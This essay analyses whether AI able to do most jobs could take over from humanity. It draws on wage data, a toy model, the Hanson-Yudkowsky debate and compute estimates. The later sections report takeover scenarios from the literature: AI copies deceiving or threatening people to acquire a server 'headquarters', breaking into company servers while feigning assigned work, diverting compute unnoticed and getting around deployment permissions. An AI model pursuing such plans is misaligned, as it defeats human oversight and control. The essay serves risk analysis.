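# Does AI that can do most jobs have the ability to take over? The argument and the evidence

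## What the argument claims

One argument in research on AI risk is that AI able to do most paid jobs could also take over, meaning it could seize control from humanity against its will and humans could not take it back. People are paid to do AI research, break into computer systems and plan strategy, so AI that could do most jobs would be able to do these things too. Many copies of an AI with those skills, running at once, could then overpower humanity if they tried, the argument goes.

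In steps:

1. AI can do most economically valuable work.
2. AI research, hacking and strategic planning (from here on, "the three jobs") are economically valuable work.
3. So AI can do the three jobs.
4. Doing the three jobs at a professional level, in many copies, is enough for a takeover.
5. So AI has the ability to take over.

An AI could do most jobs and still be unable to do the three jobs in step 3, so that step also needs the premise that abilities arrive together, making an AI that is good at most work good at those three jobs too. This is the generality premise, and step 4 is the sufficiency premise. A reader can accept either and reject the other. Someone might expect AI to match professional hackers and strategists soon, but think people could still defeat it with armies and police forces or by switching it off. Someone else might agree that a vast workforce of such professionals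 could take over the world, but doubt that an AI competent at bookkeeping and customer service would be any good at strategy.

The three jobs are on the list because each would help an AI that wanted control. AI research could make it more capable, or cheaper to run and so more numerous. Hacking could give it access to other people's computers, money and equipment. Planning would let it work out when to act and what to hide until then. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, recaps a longer list by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which adds manipulating people, generating wealth and developing weapons. Bostrom had in mind "cognitive superpowers", abilities far beyond any human's. The argument here requires only ordinary professional skill and relies on the number of AIs to make up the difference.

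Karnofsky comes close to making the whole argument in another post, *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, which asks how capable AI would have to be to put people out of work permanently. If AI drove every truck in America, more than three million people would lose their jobs. If the past is a guide, they would find others, since after centuries of automation unemployment was about the same as it had been fifty years earlier. To keep those drivers out of work permanently, AI would have to beat them at essentially every task anyone would pay for, including caregiving and intricate manual work. Karnofsky doubts that such an AI would be far from one that could do everything successful scientists and engineers do. He suspects that anyone who expects decades between the two is assuming that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines.

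Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, reaches a similar conclusion by considering influence, which people gain by earning wages, but also by investing, making alliances and persuading one another. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, finds it implausible that humans could become unemployable and yet remain competitive at political strategy and persuasion. This is the generality premise. Neither author offers measurements to support it, and Karnofsky calls his own case an intuition. Both also assume more capable AI than step 1 does. Karnofsky's AI does essentially all the work that some group of people could do, and Grace's does everything better than humans. The inference is less secure if the AI does only most work.

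### What counts as a takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales gives a similar definition, in which a takeover involves AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. This excludes cases where humans lose power but no AI takes it from them, such as when a group of people uses AI to seize power for themselves, or when AI makes the world too complicated for anyone to steer.

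Bales also notices a gap that much of the literature passes over. Showing that AI systems could gain a great deal of power does not yet show that humans would lose theirs. He distinguishes three kinds of loss:

- *Domination*: AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do.
- *Incapacitation*: people can no longer secure food, shelter, friendships and the other makings of a decent life.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity has no influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

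Discussions of takeover are usually about disenfranchisement. Bales concludes that the most radical losses would require extremely strong forms of AI power, and that the case for expecting AI to become that powerful is still speculative. This is a problem for the sufficiency premise in particular, because professional skill would have to give AI more power for the premise to hold.

Extinction is a possible result of a takeover but not part of the definition. Karnofsky uses the term "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and humans would survive the last two. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks takeover is too unclear a concept to use in forecasts, because people disagree about what would count. She prefers to ask when there will be a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, with their chips, power plants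 and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching that point would soon break down. But Cotra grants that they might hold firm control of the world while still relying on people for key physical work. If so, AI systems could become able to take over well before they are self-sufficient, and without robots that can do everything a human body can.

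The argument concludes that the AI systems would have takeover capability, which means they could take over if they tried, whether or not they ever would. Political philosophers have long treated power this way. A master who never gives an order still has power over a slave, and Bales allows that sufficiently capable and numerous AI systems in charge of armies and economies could likewise dominate people without exercising their power.

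### How much work is "most"

The wording of step 1 comes from the AI industry. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Here, broad labor automation means the point at which AI can do most such work, whether or not firms have replaced the workers. A stricter definition of AGI, which Planned Obsolescence quotes from Wikipedia, requires AI that can "match or surpass human capabilities across virtually all cognitive tasks".

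How much the argument depends on the generality premise varies with which of the two definitions is used. AI research, hacking and strategic planning are all cognitive tasks, so an AI that met the stricter definition would almost certainly be able to do them, and step 3 would need almost no further support. An AI that met OpenAI's definition could in principle fail at all three, provided it could do enough other work. OpenAI's definition is harder to meet in one respect, because much paid work is physical. An AI without robots might be able to do all research and planning and still fall short of "most economically valuable work", depending on how that is counted. An AI could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other, so a claim that "AGI" would be able to take over means little unless the speaker specifies the definition.

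People have been claiming for some time that AGI is already here. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball described the model Claude Opus 4.5 as basically AGI, or at least as meeting OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed, arguing that the model could not yet do various useful things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched GPT-6 Astra in September, he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, and he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, treats this exchange as proof that the phrase has become marketing. If the definition in OpenAI's charter had been met and the argument were sound, AI would already be able to take over. Brockman did not claim this, and the term is too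 loose to establish step 1, which requires tests of what AI can do on actual work.

### Ability, deployment and motive

The argument is only about what AI is able to do, not whether it has replaced workers or wants power. Debates about AI and jobs tend to confuse these three questions.

AI could be able to do most jobs years before it replaces the people doing them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, uses "takeoff" for the speed at which capabilities improve and "diffusion" for the speed at which they change the economy. Capabilities may improve greatly inside a laboratory before anyone outside has used the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists factors that can slow adoption, including organisational friction, the work of fitting AI into existing systems, and cost. Even an AI that outperformed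 people at everything would not necessarily put them out of work, because it can be more productive to leave some tasks to people while the AI does something more valuable. Low unemployment is therefore poor evidence that AI lacks the ability to do most jobs.

Ability is harder to separate from deployment for a takeover than for a job. An AI can be able to write contracts before any law firm buys it, but whether it could seize power depends partly on what people have already given it control over. AI systems that operate drones, manage companies and maintain the servers they run on would be better placed to take over than equally skilled systems in a test environment. Karnofsky expects wide deployment to give AI systems this kind of opportunity. He adds that a world with few AI systems could be more dangerous in some ways, because a single one that began copying itself would face little competition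 for server space. Step 4 mentions skill and numbers but not deployment, and a careful version would have to specify how much deployment it assumes.

Motive is a separate question. The usual reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so a system built to pursue goals may seek them too. Bales sets out this reasoning but is only partly persuaded. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, in part because people will act to reduce the risk. Karnofsky leaves motive for later posts and supposes that, for some odd reason, every AI is trying to overthrow humanity. He argues that people should worry about anything that would win such a fight, even before they know whether it would start one.

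In the discussion under Grace's post *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, readers objected along these lines. One argued that total unemployment would not by itself kill everyone, because even if a single person controlled every AI doing every job, that person and their family would still eat. Another wrote that if an AI went rogue and launched nuclear weapons, unemployment would not be the cause of the deaths. Both objections are fair, and Grace says that either outcome could happen without the other, and that humans could lose their jobs and do well if the AI cared about them in the right way. But neither objection affects the argument about ability, which is that the same skills would make both unemployment and a takeover possible, whether or not one causes the other.

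### What is at stake

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and co-authors described how humanity could lose control without anyone seizing it, a process they called gradual disempowerment. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People have explicit controls, such as votes and consumer choice. These systems also need people to work in them, which has kept them roughly in line with human interests. As AI takes over the work, that need disappears and the controls weaken. A state that can collect taxes and run its offices without its citizens has less reason to listen to them. Losses in one area add to losses in the others, and Kulveit and co-authors think the process could end in human extinction.

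The gradual disempowerment scenario, like the takeover argument, starts with AI that can replace people across the economy. If the argument holds, such AI could already take over suddenly, so the gradual scenario assumes that it exists for years without doing so, and defenders of the scenario need to explain why. Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress, makes a version of this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI systems are badly misaligned, meaning that their goals differ sharply from what their developers intended, the danger is an ordinary power grab. If they are well aligned, they will warn people about what is happening and help to stop it. Gradual disempowerment is a distinct threat only if AI stays slightly misaligned but does not seek power, and Davidson doubts that this would last once millions of AI systems were working on alignment.

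He also thinks that people would keep their influence through ownership. Wages would vanish, but humans, though perhaps very few of them, would still receive income from capital. Kulveit's side could reply that ownership depends on the state enforcing it, and that a state run by AI might not do so reliably. People might then own capital in name without controlling it, much as the British tax authority collects revenue in the king's name but the king has little say in how it is spent.

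In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the slow scenario a "Phase 2" problem, which humanity will face only if it has already solved alignment and survived the faster dangers. He thinks it matters anyway, and adds that "gradual" may mean only a few years.

If the argument fails, there could be a period of mass automation in which AI does most of the work but could not defeat humans by force. Scott Alexander sketches something like this in Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, where people hand the economy to millions of AI systems of roughly human ability. At first people could do enough damage that the AI systems would have no reason to attack, but human power declines until this is no longer true. The length of this period would matter a great deal, because people could still change course during it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we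 need social singularity?*, complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment show societies sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although history suggests there would be organised resistance and serious conflict. Such resistance would be more likely to succeed if the AI systems that had taken people's jobs could not also overthrow their governments by force.

The danger could also come before mass automation. Karnofsky sees a solid chance that AI able to do the work of scientists will arrive before AI that leaves low-skilled workers with nothing to do, since research may need less motor control and social skill. This would not refute the argument that broad labor automation is enough for takeover capability, because it could be sufficient without being necessary. But the argument would be much less useful as a warning, since AI capable of takeover could exist while most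 people still had jobs.

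## Whether "most work" includes AI research, hacking and strategy

Step 3 of the argument is that AI able to do most work can do AI research, hacking and strategy. This does not follow by logic alone, because the people who do those three jobs earn only a small part of all wages.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the number of employees and their mean pay for about 830 American occupations. None of them exactly matches AI research, hacking or strategy. AI researchers work under several computing titles, and the closest match for a professional hacker is an information security analyst, whose job is mostly to keep hackers out. A generous count would include every computer and mathematical occupation, including help desk staff, and, for strategic planning, all chief executives and all management analysts, who advise organisations on how to run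 themselves. Multiplying employees by mean pay gives each group's rough share of wages.

| Occupations | Employees | Mean annual wage | Share of all wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 5,260,110 | $120,080 | 5.8% |
| Management analysts | 898,280 | $113,790 | 0.9% |
| Chief executives | 204,350 | $269,630 | 0.5% |
| Everyone else | 149,132,990 | | 92.7% |

An AI could do over 92% of American work, measured by wages, and still fail at AI research, hacking and strategy. If the country's 3.5 million general and operations managers also count as strategists, the figure falls to 88%.

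The gap is wider if we count only computer and information research scientists, the occupation closest to AI research. There are 37,200 of them, compared with 4.3 million home health and personal care aides. They earn about 0.05% of all wages, so an AI could do 99.9% of work, measured by wages, and still be unable to do theirs.

The shares are approximate. The annual figures assume a working year of 2,080 hours, which overstates what part-time workers earn. The survey also excludes the self-employed, most of farming and all military occupations, including the officers who plan wars. Correcting for these problems would not raise the share from a few percent of wages to a majority.

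These figures show only what is logically possible. An AI that could nurse, build houses and keep accounts but could not program would be very unlike today's systems, which are much better at programming than at plumbing. To conclude that an AI that can do most work can also do the three jobs, the argument needs a reason to think such a lopsided AI is unlikely.

### "All work" or "most work"

Step 3 is valid if we read "most work" as "all work", since an AI that can do every job can do AI research, hacking and strategy. But the argument then shows very little, because step 1 already contains the conclusion, so anyone who doubts that AI will ever be a competent strategist will reject step 1. The argument also becomes a poor warning, since AI may master research and hacking years before it can do manual jobs such as plumbing.

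If we read the step as a claim about "most work", it implies that progress on ordinary jobs is evidence about AI's ability to seize power, which a reader might not already believe. This version would matter to a government watching the labour market, and it depends on the generality premise.

Some readings fall between the two. "Most work" could mean most of the tasks within every occupation, so the AI could do most of what a hacker does. The tasks it can't do might still stop it, for instance if it could find a flaw in a network but could not move through the network unnoticed. The stricter definition of AGI, which covers virtually all cognitive tasks, is close to the "all work" reading, so it makes step 1 harder to establish.

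"Most" also depends on how one counts. The three groups in the table earn 7.3% of wages but make up only 4.1% of employees, and a count of distinct tasks would give another figure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) raise a similar problem for general intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Giving a system one overall score requires dividing thinking into types of task and deciding how much each type matters, and equally reasonable weights could give a very different score. Wages at least weren't invented as weights for this purpose, but they reflect what employers will pay for, which has no particular connection to what would help an AI take over.

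### A toy model

A simple model can show how much the generality premise adds. The numbers in it are made up for illustration and do not come from any study of real AI systems. Suppose that

ability at job i = √ρ·g + √(1−ρ)·e_i

Here g is the AI's general level, which is the same for every job, and e_i is a bonus or penalty for job i alone, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the general level matters. If g varies across AI systems with a standard deviation of 1, ρ is also the correlation between their abilities at any two jobs. An AI passes a job if its ability at that job is above a threshold, which is the same for every job.

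An AI that can do 80% of jobs has about an even chance (0.8³, or 51%) of being able to do three jobs picked at random. For an AI that can do 95% of jobs, the chance is 86%. A 95% chance requires an AI that can do about 98.3% of jobs.

These results do not depend on ρ. Once we know what share of jobs an AI passes, a strong general level gives no extra reason to expect it to pass any particular three. But ρ does affect how long the remaining gaps last. For the AI to go from passing 50% of jobs to passing 99%, g has to rise by 2.33·√((1−ρ)/ρ), which is 0.78 if ρ is 0.9 and 2.33 if ρ is 0.5. If g rose by one unit a year, this would take about nine months in the first case and about two years and four months in the second. The generality premise therefore supports "soon after" better than "at the same time". Estimating ρ for real systems requires statistics on benchmark scores.

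The model assumes that the three jobs have nothing special in common, but hacking and AI research both involve a lot of programming. If an AI that is unusually good at one of the three tends to be unusually good at the others, the chance of passing all three is higher than the model implies. For an AI that passes 80% of jobs, that chance would be between 0.51 and 0.8.

It matters more whether the three jobs are systematically easy or hard for AI. The table below shows what happens if the threshold for these jobs is higher or lower by one standard deviation of the job-specific part of ability.

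| Share of all jobs passed | Chance of passing all three if they are typical | If they are harder | If they are easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | under 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.75 | over 0.99 |

When AI passes 80% of jobs, the chance could be from 8% to 90%, depending on something that the share of jobs passed doesn't measure. A strong general factor would still limit the delay. g would have to rise by a third of a unit to make up for the harder threshold if ρ is 0.9, and by a full unit if ρ is 0.5.

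Which column applies is unclear and may differ between the three jobs. Hackers and AI researchers work at computers, and a program can often check whether an attack succeeded or a model improved, so an AI can practise many times and learn from the results. A political or military plan may take years to succeed or fail, and its opponents adapt in the meantime. If AI struggles with strategy, it could be an excellent hacker and researcher and still not meet the conditions of step 3.

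### The case that abilities arrive together

The simplest reason to believe the generality premise is that jobs have a lot in common. A hospital manager and a hacker both have to understand their situation, keep a goal in mind over many steps, notice when something has gone wrong and learn from it. An AI that could do these things in most jobs would already have much of what it needs for the rest.

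An article on the forum LessWrong, *general intelligence*, develops this argument with the example of an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain. To such a person, captaining a ship and working as a smith look like entirely different skills, because ships and anvils are such different objects. Yet humans are better than chimpanzees at learning both, as well as mathematics and engineering, and evolution did not prepare humans for each of these separately. The article concludes that the tasks must share some mental work that human brains do better than chimpanzee brains.

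The article adds that people will tend to underestimate how much tasks share. The differences between a ship and an anvil are easy to see, but seeing what the work has in common requires a theory of how brains operate, and those theories are incomplete. In the past, learning about the brain has made different skills look more alike. If we expect that to continue, we should already believe they are more alike than they seem.

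The article describes someone who hopes to build an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. The two abilities are so similar that engineers would have to work to separate them. Some of the three jobs are similarly close to ordinary work. For example, an AI that finds software flaws so a company can fix them finds the same flaws an attacker would use. It is less clear which common job is that similar to planning the overthrow of a government.

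The article also discusses the idea's limits. Some researchers expected that only a general AI could play Go better than people, but a specialised program was enough. If most jobs are like Go in this respect, AI could do most work without being able to do much else.

The best reply is that few jobs are like Go. The rules of Go never change, but a shopkeeper has to deal with late deliveries, angry customers and a leaking roof, and can't list the problems in advance. A program that could handle only foreseen problems could not do the job. Automating a wide range of jobs would therefore be much better evidence of generality than success at any one task, however difficult.

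*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends judging how general a mind is by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows. In its example, Alice and Beth move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Beth can find her way anywhere in town, though Alice may be faster on the routes she knows.

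This distinction matters for step 3. If an AI can do most jobs because it learned each one quickly, as Beth would, it could probably learn the three jobs too, even if it cannot do them yet. If developers instead trained it on one job after another, at great expense, until they had covered most of the economy, its record would be more like Alice's list of routes, and would be weak evidence about the jobs they had skipped. Both systems would satisfy step 1. Telling them apart would require knowing how much training each job took and how well the AI does work it has never seen. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that there is no mature theory of generality that could settle the matter in advance.

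### The case that skills come separately

In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued about these questions with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts. They mainly debated whether a single AI project could improve its system so fast that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks, which they called "foom". But the dispute depended partly on what intelligence is. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, with a summary by Kaj Sotala that also draws on their in-person debate in 2011.

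Hanson compared a mind to a city. Someone might see that New York's roads and subways are in the wrong places and build a better-planned city somewhere else. Few people would move there, because a city's value comes mostly from what has accumulated in it. Hanson thought that, in the same way, a mind is good at things mainly because it holds many facts, routines and strategies, and that its overall design matters less. People and machines acquire this content bit by bit.

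Yudkowsky thought a mind was more like a car, a single machine that turns inputs into outputs. He also compared it to an economy, which can't make toasters without also being able to make dishwashers and light bulbs, because they all need the same factories, materials and skills. A chess computer such as Deep Blue can beat people at one thing in an inhuman way. But on this view, an AI that did biological research the way people do would need a design general enough to do many other things.

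They also disagreed about why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky pointed out that the two species have mostly the same brain areas, and concluded that a small difference in design must matter a great deal. Hanson doubted that the difference was in design. He suggested that humans may have become more capable because they are social and easily taught, which let them pass on what they learned. If so, much of what looks like general intelligence is accumulated culture, and the comparison with chimpanzees is weak evidence about whether an AI with some human skills would have the others.

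Hanson makes the same case in notes of a conversation published by the funder Open Philanthropy (2016), where he compares intelligence to the industries of an economy. A software advance may put Google far ahead in its own industry without making it better at others, and similarly, an insight that improves an AI in one area might not help it elsewhere. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also says that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general, and that the more specific ones provide most of the value.

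An obvious objection is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests some general ability behind them all. Hanson answers this in *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. He argues that if every task draws on many separate parts of the brain, any two tasks will share many parts, so scores on them will rise and fall together even without a general ability. The passage makes fifteen such points in one paragraph. When a reader complained that the works it cites make a much weaker case, Muehlhauser agreed.

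This answer counts against a single general ability, but it does little to weaken the generality premise. Suppose there is a large pool of separate, equally important skills, and each job needs a random 90% of them. Abilities at any two jobs would then have a correlation of about 0.9, the same as in the toy model with ρ at 0.9. To do most jobs, an AI would almost certainly need nearly all the skills in the pool, and it would then have most of what the three jobs require. So even if Hanson is right about how minds work, step 3 could still hold when AI can automate labor broadly.

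The premise fails only if AI research, hacking and strategy need important skills that few other jobs use. They might, if Hanson is right that the most valuable tools are the specific ones. A good strategist, for example, may depend on a sense of how particular rivals will react, which bookkeeping or customer service would not teach. Yudkowsky's best reply is that learning is itself a skill, and a mind with a good enough method of learning could acquire these specific tools quickly. He asked whether there might be other master tricks for learning faster, like the scientific method. Hanson answered that most innovation consists of small gains and that large jumps are rare.

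The AI systems built since then partly support both views. Hanson thought that, besides a good design and a lot of raw data, an AI would need a large stock of knowledge to make sense of what it read. Yudkowsky imagined something more like a baby, with much less built in. Language models start with almost no built-in knowledge and learn from raw text, and the same model can then write contracts, computer programs and poems, which looks more like Yudkowsky's picture. But they need far more text than any child hears, and developers give them a great deal of further training on particular kinds of work, as Hanson might have expected. Researchers would have to measure how much each skill depends on this extra training.

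Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, are sceptical for another reason. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with failures that few people would make. IQ scores may go along with wider abilities in humans, but an AI's excellent score on such a test is no guide to what else it can do. This is a good objection to inferring takeover capability from a test score. It has less force against step 1, which supposes that AI succeeds across most of the economy. Such an AI would count as highly general even by their own definition. But they would still expect it to have surprising gaps, and their account doesn't rule out a gap in AI research, hacking or strategy.

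Biologists have had a similar argument about animals. The review *The evolution of general intelligence* finds that recent studies are consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but says the primate results in particular need further tests. It also suggests that some of animals' specialised abilities develop automatically, while others start as general learning and become automatic with practice. If AI is similar, finding that it has separate skills would not show that it acquired them separately.

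### Many narrow services

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky pictured a single system that improves itself, while Hanson expected many AI systems that would share improvements across a wide economy. Eric Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, also describes many systems, which he called comprehensive AI services. Each provides a bounded service, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Together they could cover every task that people want done, including developing new services. The economy as a whole would then have general ability, even if no single system were a general agent with its own goals.

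If Drexler is right, AI could do most work without any single AI doing most of it. The generality premise could then fail in another way, because a bookkeeping service and a security-testing service might both exist without either being able to do the other's job. Even if AI research, hacking and strategy each had their own service, a takeover would require something to combine them for that purpose.

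Defenders of the takeover argument have two good replies. First, people will want services that combine other services. A company that buys research, planning and security separately will pay for a system that coordinates them, and that system may only need to know how to request the other services. Second, a developer that can sell one model to lawyers, programmers and call centres has little reason to pay for building a separate system for each. The industry has largely developed this way since 2019, with a few general-purpose models doing many kinds of work.

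Drexler's side could answer that a model can be broad while each use of it is narrow. A company may run thousands of copies of the same model, each with a small task, limited access and no information about the others' work. The model would have the skills for all three jobs, but no copy would be in a position to use them together. This is a serious reply, but anyone who makes it accepts that the model has the ability and is relying on how people deploy it and what they permit it to do. If only permissions separate the tasks, step 3 still holds, and the disagreement is then about whether those permissions would stop AI systems that were trying to get around them.

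If, as Drexler suggests, developing new AI services is itself a service, then a collection of services that can do AI research but not hacking or strategy might be able to build a service that does the missing job.

### Defining the danger by the tasks themselves

A different response is to leave "most work" out of the argument. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) does this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy. He says that an AI system has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller ones working together, as long as they can almost fully automate the tasks, so the definition also covers a collection of services like Drexler's.

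The definition does not depend on whether AI can do other jobs, such as bookkeeping or nursing, and does not need the generality premise. An AI that could do only research, hacking and strategy might satisfy it, but an AI that could do 93% of work by wages and none of the tasks on the list would not. To find out whether a system has advanced capabilities, one would test it on those tasks rather than look at the labour market.

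In another respect the definition is more demanding than step 3, because Carlsmith's systems have to outperform the best humans, while step 3 requires only professional skill. A thousand competent hackers would meet step 3 but not this standard, unless together they could do what the best human hackers cannot.

Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise. Which tasks grant power depends on the technology and society of the time. Skill at hacking, for example, matters more where computers control power stations and banks. Carlsmith also says that the definition deliberately includes some weaker systems that might pose little threat even in aggregate. It is meant to be closer to a necessary condition for danger than a sufficient one, and Carlsmith doubts that any threshold of ability is both. Carlsmith prefers a more precise threshold, that machines can do roughly any task better and more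 cheaply than human workers, but does not think the danger requires reaching it. This threshold is close to the "all work" reading of step 1.

Someone who adopts Carlsmith's definition gives up the inference from doing ordinary jobs to being able to seize power, which is the most striking part of the takeover argument. But they no longer have to settle the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky before deciding whether a particular system is dangerous. They still have to show that skill at the tasks in that definition would be enough for the system to defeat people who were trying to stop it.

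## Whether professional skill is enough for a takeover

Early writing on AI takeover usually assumed an AI far more capable than any professional. The six "cognitive superpowers" in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* include extreme versions of the three jobs. Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the chapter on these superpowers, that Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that only matched good human hackers would fall far short of that standard.

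Bostrom's AI reaches that level by doing AI research. Researchers build a system that can improve itself a little, and the system then becomes the main contributor to its own improvement and may acquire any superpowers it lacks. It plans in secret while pretending to be harmless, then acts openly. If self-improvement can go that far, AI research is the only one of the three jobs the AI needs to be able to do at the start.

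The sufficiency premise requires much less skill, and one of Bostrom's own conclusions gives it some support. He thinks an agent with only human intelligence could take over much of the reachable universe if it were patient, careful about catastrophic risks, free of internal conflict and unopposed. Human professionals can't take over the world, partly because other people would stop them and because they don't all want the same thing. Defenders of the premise have to explain how many AI copies would overcome both problems.

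### Numbers instead of superpowers

Karnofsky's 2022 argument on Cold Takes replaces superior skill with numbers. He imagines a single AI system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same chips to run a great many copies. His estimate comes from two figures, adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra:

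10³⁰ operations to train ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second to run = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. This would be like adding 6% to the world's working-age population of about five billion. It would be over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and over a hundred times the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money as programmers or traders, rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on it. Karnofsky thinks this many copies with human skills would threaten civilisation if they were trying to disempower humanity.

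Besides research, hacking and strategy, these copies trade, invent things and persuade people, which is how they pay for the takeover and find help. An AI with only the first three skills would need some other source of money and allies.

Karnofsky agrees that people could make a takeover harder by switching off the servers, and says the AI systems would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories without interference. They might use payment, deception or threats to get people to buy the property in their own names. They might also break into the company's servers and pretend to still be doing their assigned work. If they already operated military drones, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government. Once the headquarters was strong enough, countries might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states today.

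Karnofsky compares the danger to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack us using only the internet. The comparison leaves out that those people would own their planet, while AI copies would start on machines that humans own, power and can inspect. The argument therefore depends at least as much on the copies getting a headquarters of their own as on their numbers. Karnofsky calls his account of how they would get one speculative.

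### How many copies there could be

The figure of 300 million depends on a training run of 10³⁰ operations, which is larger than anyone could carry out today. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full use, they would need about a year and a half to complete the run. Karnofsky says a later arrival date would make his numbers larger. But if AI reached this level sooner, with less training, the same arithmetic would give a smaller population. The computing power needed for a training run of 10²⁷ operations could run only about 300,000 copies for a year.

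A company can also run copies on chips it didn't need for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The table shows how many copies different amounts of hardware could run at once, assuming Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second per copy.

| Hardware | Copies | Share of working-age population |
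|---|---|---|
| Enough to perform Karnofsky's training run in a year | 300 million | 6% |
| All the world's AI chips in 2026 | 200 million | 4% |
| OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 17 million | 0.3% |

Real chips rarely reach full speed, so these numbers are too high. But a copy that runs nonstop works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee.

A different method gives a similar result for OpenAI. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) compared the amount of text that the company's models process in a day with the amount that a person reads, writes and thinks. They estimated about 7 million digital workers, although they give tens of millions in their summary. These workers could do only the narrow set of tasks that AI could already handle.

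Karnofsky's assumption that a trained system is cheap to run is the most dated part of his argument. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer on each task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that if this multiplies the computing per task by 100, a developer can run only 1% as many copies on the day a model is finished. The "millions" of copies that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated would become tens of thousands. The first human-level AI systems might even cost more than the people they could replace, in which case they could not pay for their own expansion.

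Prices from 2025 show that this can happen. Ord calculated in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour on tasks at the limit of its ability, half of which it failed. Whether costs are rising overall is disputed. By another calculation, the cost of AI relative to human labour has not risen from one leading model to the next. The research group METR has since tried to measure the budget above which a person gives better results for the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, agents did better on small budgets and people did better on large ones.

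Most of the chips would also be busy. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that a laboratory would use about 60% of its computing power to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% to run experiments. AI systems planning a takeover would have to take computing power from one of these uses without anyone noticing, at least until they had their own servers.

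Growth could make up for much of this. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and two more years at that rate would raise the number of copies from 17 million to about 270 million. Spending is also still climbing at other companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But the leading companies can't outgrow the rest of the industry forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that they will eventually need the world to build chips and data centres faster, and the world already spends close to $1 trillion a year on them.

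Speed matters as well as numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. That is as much thinking as 50 million people could do, though a superintelligent AI goes beyond the premise of AI that can do most jobs.

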